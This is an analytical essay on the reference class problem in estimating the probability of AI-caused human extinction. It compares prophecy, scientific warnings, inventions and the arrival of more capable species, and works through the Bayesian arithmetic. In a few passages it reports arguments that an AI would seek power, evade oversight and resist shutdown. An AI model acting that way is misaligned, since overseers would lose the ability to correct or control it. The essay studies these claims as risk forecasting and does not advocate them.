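Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek illustrates it with his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share of people who reach 80 differs between those groups. Combining more and more descriptions eventually leaves a group containing only Hájek, and we don't yet know whether he will reach 80.

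Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency within a group, as many philosophers think. A theory can avoid the problem by accepting almost any consistent set of beliefs, but then it gives nobody a reason to act on the probabilities. He proposes treating every probability as conditional, meaning the probability of one thing given another. A man's chance of reaching 80 can then be low given that he smokes and high given that he is a professor, without contradiction. Hájek admits that this leaves the practical question open, since an insurer still has to decide which condition to use.

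The probability of catastrophe may be tiny among cases where a prophet has announced one, and substantial among cases where a far more capable species has arrived. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The narrowest class for an AI far more capable than people is empty, so a forecaster has to use a broader one. Each way of broadening it ignores some features of the case. The arrival of superhuman AI is also a single case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools cannot solve the problem for a single case, though they can reduce it for someone making many predictions at once.

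Some of the candidate classes contain warnings, and they show how often such warnings are right. Others contain events, such as new inventions, and show how often such events end in disaster, whether or not anyone warned of it.

### A god-like being is coming

The best-known case for treating AI warnings as prophecy is Briggs (2022), *The AI messiah*. Briggs imagines a man who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. If people are unprepared, they will all die or suffer hell on Earth. If they prepare, they will have heaven on Earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have this form. He gives such arguments almost no weight, because the many earlier claims of this kind have all been wrong. Surveys of worried experts would not change his mind much, since believers in earlier prophecies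 also had respected figures to defer to.

Briggs's argument from resemblance is stronger than the newspaper columns' version because he compares the content of the claims rather than how they sound. When a reader asked which reference class he meant, he answered all claims that a god-like creature may arrive soon, with paradise for the prepared and death for everyone else. That class is narrower than all predictions of great change and broader than predictions about one technology.

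The reader had replied with three other warnings that a sceptic could have dismissed. A physicist warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming, a doctor warned in January 2020 about a new disease, and a scout told the Aztec court in 1519 that strangers had landed in giant boats. In the reader's telling, some priests think the god Quetzalcoatl has returned, and the ruler ignores them because priests' forecasts have always failed. (Many historians think later writers invented the Quetzalcoatl story.) The Spaniards and their local allies soon destroyed the empire. The reader thought European conquest resembled the AI warnings at least as closely as Christianity does, because a small group with better technology overwhelmed a far larger society.

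The conquest examples show that Briggs's boundary is not the only natural one, but they don't supply a base rate. The reader chose them because they ended badly, which is also how Clarke and Eddy chose their Cassandras. A fair count would include every society that met far better-armed outsiders, even those that stayed independent, as Japan did after an American fleet forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Conquest also rarely killed everybody, so it is better evidence about losing control than about extinction. And the Aztecs had no say in what the Spaniards were like, whereas people build AI systems and can try to make them safe.

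Independent claims are also hard to count in the prophecy class. The same reader doubted that there are many independent messianic claims, because Christianity is by far the largest source of them and most small religions have no messiah about to transform the world. After 200 independent failures, a simple formula, explained below, gives a 0.25% chance that the next such claim is true. If those 200 were variations on only three independent claims, the formula would give 12.5%.

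It also matters why the prophecies failed. Miller's arithmetic could not have worked, because the Book of Daniel contains no information about the year 1844. Another commenter asked what we should think if Briggs's man could show that praying to the approaching god worked, that companies had earned billions from industrial prayer, and that prayers grew more effective every year. It would then be sensible to take the god's approach seriously. The comparison is fair for the claim that very powerful AI is coming, but it doesn't help with the claim that the AI will kill us, since working prayers would be little evidence of what the god wants.

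Briggs later said that he would separate two ideas if he wrote the post again. He still thought messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong. But he also thought that people from cultures shaped by Christianity or Judaism may use messianic language to express fears that have other grounds, so the familiar language is no reason to be complacent about AI. This is a large concession, because if the language comes from the speaker's culture, it is poor evidence about the danger, and the claim may not belong in the reference class of prophecies.

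### Scientific warnings about a hazard

People who take AI warnings seriously would prefer to class them with scientists' warnings about ozone or asbestos. Many AI warnings do come from researchers who study the systems they warn about, but they belong in this class only if they have the kind of support that made the other warnings credible. Molina and Rowland's ozone warning, for example, rested on chemistry that laboratories could check.

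The nearest thing to a mechanism in the AI case is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find money, influence and its own continued operation useful, and so would try to gain power and avoid being switched off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a version of this idea strong enough to lead AI systems to disempower humanity. It finds that neither an informal argument nor a set of mathematical theorems offered in support by other researchers establishes that version. The strong version could still be true, but a central step in the AI argument rests on disputed reasoning, whereas the ozone chemists had reactions they could test.

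The direct evidence is also mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is a broader and more recent review, with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), the report describes how people could lose control of systems that learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. It adds that current systems may show early signs, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

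AI warnings therefore have more support than Miller had and less than Molina and Rowland had in 1974. They fit the scientific class best when they concern smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 70%. These figures are close to Mazur's 58% for valid warnings, and the harms are similar in kind.

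But human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as an event with 50 deaths. Mazur's list contains no true warning of extinction and could not have contained one. Even someone convinced that AI researchers are as careful as chemists would be wrong to take 58% as the prior probability that AI will kill everybody.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tried to use reference classes to estimate the risk from superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt and describes his own as rough and non-academic. He asked how often events like the arrival of superhuman AI had caused extinction, or something comparable, within 10 years, 50 years, or their whole course. The table gives his results for 50 years.

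| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats to humanity | Estimated extinction risk from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| More capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions | Threatening inventions that did not cause extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
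| AI systems so far | Recorded incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

He started by weighting all estimates equally, then gave less weight to those that largely repeated one another and more to a few that seemed especially relevant. Among the reference classes, he gave the most weight to more capable species, followed by known threats to humanity, and far less to the other three. He invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and try other weights.

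Freitas-Groff points out an obvious weakness in the low figures for known threats. An AI with a reason to kill people might search for survivors, which an asteroid doesn't do. On the other hand, scientists have studied those threats well enough to calculate a risk, and one could argue that a less proven danger deserves a lower figure. He has little faith in the estimates from past AI incidents, because those incidents involved so few deaths that none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data.

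Freitas-Groff's main result is a prior probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The average across all the classes is about 4% using an ordinary (arithmetic) mean and about 0.03% using a geometric mean, so two people could accept all of his classes and weights and still disagree by a factor of more than 100. The largest estimates dominate an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes a root, so very small ones pull it down sharply. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is 0.1%.

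He also estimated what share of the resources now available to people would come under AI control. The estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with a mean of 16% to 26%. He was surprised that this was so much higher than the risk of extinction. Many AI warnings concern the permanent loss of human control as well as death, and he thinks the probability of either outcome lies between the two sets of figures. AI could run much of the economy while people still decided what it did, so the higher figures are not estimates of catastrophe.

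### Threatening inventions

The inventions class shows most clearly how counting can decide the result. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. But we would also expect a short run of safe inventions if the true rate were 1% or 5%, so the forecaster needs a way to estimate the rate from a record with no extinctions.

Freitas-Groff uses a standard method. He begins with a probability distribution for the unknown rate called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has the same effect as having already seen half an extinction and half a safe invention. After n inventions, of which k caused extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will do so is

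(0.5 + k) / (1 + n)

With no extinctions, k is 0 and the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). The estimate then depends only on n, the number of past inventions that seemed threatening.

Freitas-Groff made three counts, starting from a timeline of historic inventions. He first picked out every invention that he could make up a story about causing something like extinction, and his result implies about 81. He then grouped these into distinct categories, which leaves about nine. Finally, he worked out the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call an extinction risk and applied it to the past, which gives about seven.

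The table adds a count of 1,000, for a critic who wants to include inventions in general. It also shows results for a different prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and gives a probability of 1/(n + 2). The last column shows the highest rate at which a record of n safe inventions would still have at least a 1% chance of occurring.

| Past inventions (n) | Estimate with Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Estimate with all rates equally likely | Highest rate not ruled out at 1% |
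|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.25% | 11.1% | 48% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.46% |

Counting 81 inventions instead of seven lowers the estimate tenfold, although nobody has learned anything new about AI or any of the inventions. The two counts differ only in what Freitas-Groff treated as a separate and threatening case. For example, counting the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as two inventions rather than one makes AI look slightly safer.

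A shorter list is probably more relevant, because most inventions, such as the bicycle, never looked capable of killing everyone, and their harmlessness is weak evidence about one that does. But a short list makes the result depend heavily on the prior. The 0.5 in the numerator is an assumption, and changing it to 1, as the other prior does, nearly doubles the estimate. Some inventions on the list could also still cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons, for example, count as safe here only because they have not caused human extinction so far.

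Freitas-Groff thinks this method should give an upper limit, since it starts from even odds of extinction and ignores other evidence, such as how long humanity has lasted. (Whether survival counts as evidence is disputed, but the method assumes that it does.) *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes much further, arguing that because the base rate of human extinction is zero, estimates of the threat from technology ought to start from zero. Taken literally, this would make all later evidence useless, because prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio they are multiplied by. If the advice is only to start low, the forecaster still has to decide how low.

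### The arrival of a more capable species

People who worry about AI often point out that gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions, because people are more intelligent than gorillas. Freitas-Groff takes this comparison seriously because the main arguments about AI concern intelligence in general. If intelligent agents tend to take resources without regard for others, so should intelligent animals, and we can check what happened when intelligent animals appeared.

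About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after people reached their part of the world. The share was 67% for megafauna genera (groups of related species) and 34% for large and medium-sized mammals together. Freitas-Groff also uses a projection that 16% of all mammal species will die out within the next century. So even with humans as the only newcomer, the rate ranges from 16% to 67%, depending on which animals we are compared with.

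The estimate varies even more with the choice of newcomers. Humans are one of eight living great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have not wiped out any other species. Dividing the 50% for megafauna species by eight gives an average of 6.25% per great ape species. If all 450 or so primate species count as intelligent newcomers, the average is 0.11%.

One reason to include the other apes is that greater intelligence alone does not always bring control. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has noted, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. But the AI warnings concern a system far more capable than any person, and an average over gibbons and lemurs is a strange guide to that. The human case seems the closest, but the record contains only one newcomer that killed other animals on this scale. However many animals went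 extinct, one newcomer cannot show how such arrivals usually turn out.

The mammoths' situation also differs from ours in ways that could matter. Mammoths did not design their hunters and could not discuss the danger with one another. People hunted them for meat, which an AI would not need. Freitas-Groff answers that hunting is one example of a species using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that an AI could do the same by other means.

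He found that extinction rates were higher where humans arrived suddenly. In the Americas and Australia, where the animals had never encountered humans, between 62% and 80% of the megafauna died out. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, between 11% and 26% did. Climate might explain part of this gap, but the gap still gives some support to the view that a sudden jump in AI ability would be more dangerous than gradual progress.

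A reader of the exercise suggested a closer comparison, with the other human species that were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that perhaps one of about 18 species in our genus, or 5.6%, had died out because of us. He left it out because the evidence was too uncertain. Some researchers blame changes in climate for most of those extinctions, and some groups interbred with our ancestors instead of simply dying out.

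### If no class fits

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that there is no suitable reference class for extinction by AI. They place events on a scale according to how closely the past resembles the case at hand. Coin tosses are at one end, followed by car accidents, for which an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the choice of data. Political events are harder to classify. A forecaster estimating whether Greece would leave the euro could have treated an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They place extinction by AI much further along the scale than any of these. In their view, the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and past accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence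 or lose control of it.

They accept that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", so Freitas-Groff's approach can still serve as a rough guide. Freitas-Groff considers a similar objection, that each side will just answer the other with a different reference class, and replies that some classes are more plausible than others. The exercise also shows which class a person must rely on to reach a given probability. For instance, anyone who uses past cases to put the probability of extinction above 50% has to rely heavily on the megafauna.

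Narayanan and Kapoor also think the alternatives to a reference class fail. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but they can calculate the risk by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgments, which vary enormously. Hadshar describes a tournament in 2022 in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months trying to predict such risks and persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

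A good track record would not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports the true probability, but the other never gives a figure below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better. A person could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars and still exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold without anyone being able to tell.

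This objection weakens the argument from resemblance as much as it weakens the alarmists' case. A critic who says that AI warnings are probably false because doomsday prophecies have always failed is inferring a probability from a reference class, so if no class fits, the critic has no base rate either.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not fully follow their own reasoning. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, which is sensible if you doubt the estimates. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As a commenter pointed out, people who cannot estimate a risk should be slow to say what would raise it, and should also check that their policies would be good enough if the risk were high.

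*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, suggests, among other things, that forecasters without a clear reference class can make conditional forecasts. For example, a sceptic might put the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person might put it at 10%. Both estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and say how they would revise their risk estimates if it did. The sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would move only from 10% to 10.2%.

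The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, though the reply doesn't mention it. A 1% chance of later estimating the risk at one in a thousand means the present estimate must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the sceptic's figure of one in a million. So a conditional forecast, even an invented one, can reveal an inconsistency that a single estimate would not, and no reference class is needed to find it.

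The reply also recommends watching how a group's estimates change. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate had risen to 45% by 28 January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. This example is less helpful for AI, because troops were visibly gathering at a border and the question had a near deadline. But it shows that a forecast can be useful as an alarm even when people disagree about what the first estimate should have been.

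A forecaster can also break the claim into steps and estimate each one. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends explicit models where precedents are missing, but reports that people often object to the underlying arguments without finding a specific flaw. These critics say the arguments are abstract, depend on many steps, and belong to a class of arguments that are "fairly often wrong in unexpected ways". Their objection also relies on a reference class, made up of arguments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking which assumptions matter most, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would work under a range of conditions. These questions are useful even when nobody can defend a precise probability.

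### Counting the resemblance only once

Whichever class supplies the prior, the likelihood ratio has to come from within that class. If C stands for membership of the class, T for a true warning and F for the apocalyptic features, Bayes' rule becomes

P(T | F, C) / P(not T | F, C) = [P(T | C) / P(not T | C)] × [P(F | T, C) / P(F | not T, C)]

If a critic puts a warning in the class of apocalyptic prophecies because it sounds apocalyptic, every member of that class has the features. Both probabilities in the last fraction are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and the resemblance cannot lower the odds again. Someone who starts from the 0.25% for 200 failed prophecies and then applies a ratio of 1/5 gets 0.05%, which is five times too low.

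A feature can still count as evidence if it was not used to define the class. The man in Briggs's story is vague about when God will come, so a near date would be new information about a claim in that class. But nobody could estimate its likelihood ratio, because the class contains no true warnings to compare with the false ones.

Taking the prior from a class of events, such as threatening inventions, is safer because membership doesn't depend on how people talk about the events. But a forecaster who does this should also treat the existence of warnings as evidence. Real dangers presumably attract more warnings than imaginary ones, which would raise the odds somewhat before the style of the warnings lowered them.

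Priors taken from experts need more care, because the experts have already heard the warnings. A superforecaster who gives 0.38% may have started from the failure of past doomsday predictions, in which case discounting that estimate for resemblance would count those failures twice. Worried people can make the same mistake in the other direction if they adopt the estimate of a researcher who was persuaded by the fate of the gorillas, then raise it because of the gorillas.

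### Which matters more, the prior or the resemblance

People's priors vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, among 22 participants, the sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience at the event, held at Harvard University, gave a mean of 50.5%, though people who attend a talk on AI risk are not a random sample.

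The table below uses priors of 0.1%, 3% and 30%. It applies a likelihood ratio of 2/3, which is close to the estimate for a warning with a near date, and a ratio of 1/5, which is close to the very uncertain estimate for a warning with all four apocalyptic features.

| Prior probability | After a ratio of 2/3 | After a ratio of 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 22% | 8% |

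In the middle row, for example, odds of 3 to 97 become 2 to 97 (2.0%) or 0.6 to 97 (0.6%).

The prior matters much more than the resemblance. Going from the top row to the bottom one multiplies the odds by 428, while the stronger discount divides them by only five. A person who starts at 30% and accepts that discount still ends at 8%, which is 80 times the sceptic's undiscounted estimate. The choices in Freitas-Groff's inventions class can also matter more than the resemblance. A ratio of 2/3 lowers the estimate based on seven inventions from 6.25% to 4.3%, but counting 81 inventions lowers it to 0.61% with no discount for resemblance.

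For resemblance alone to lower someone's probability from 3% to 0.1%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 1/31. The ratio can't be lower than the share of true warnings that sound apocalyptic, so at most about 3% of true warnings could sound that way. Lowering the probability from 30% to 0.1% would require a ratio of about 1/428, which means fewer than one in 400 true warnings could sound apocalyptic.
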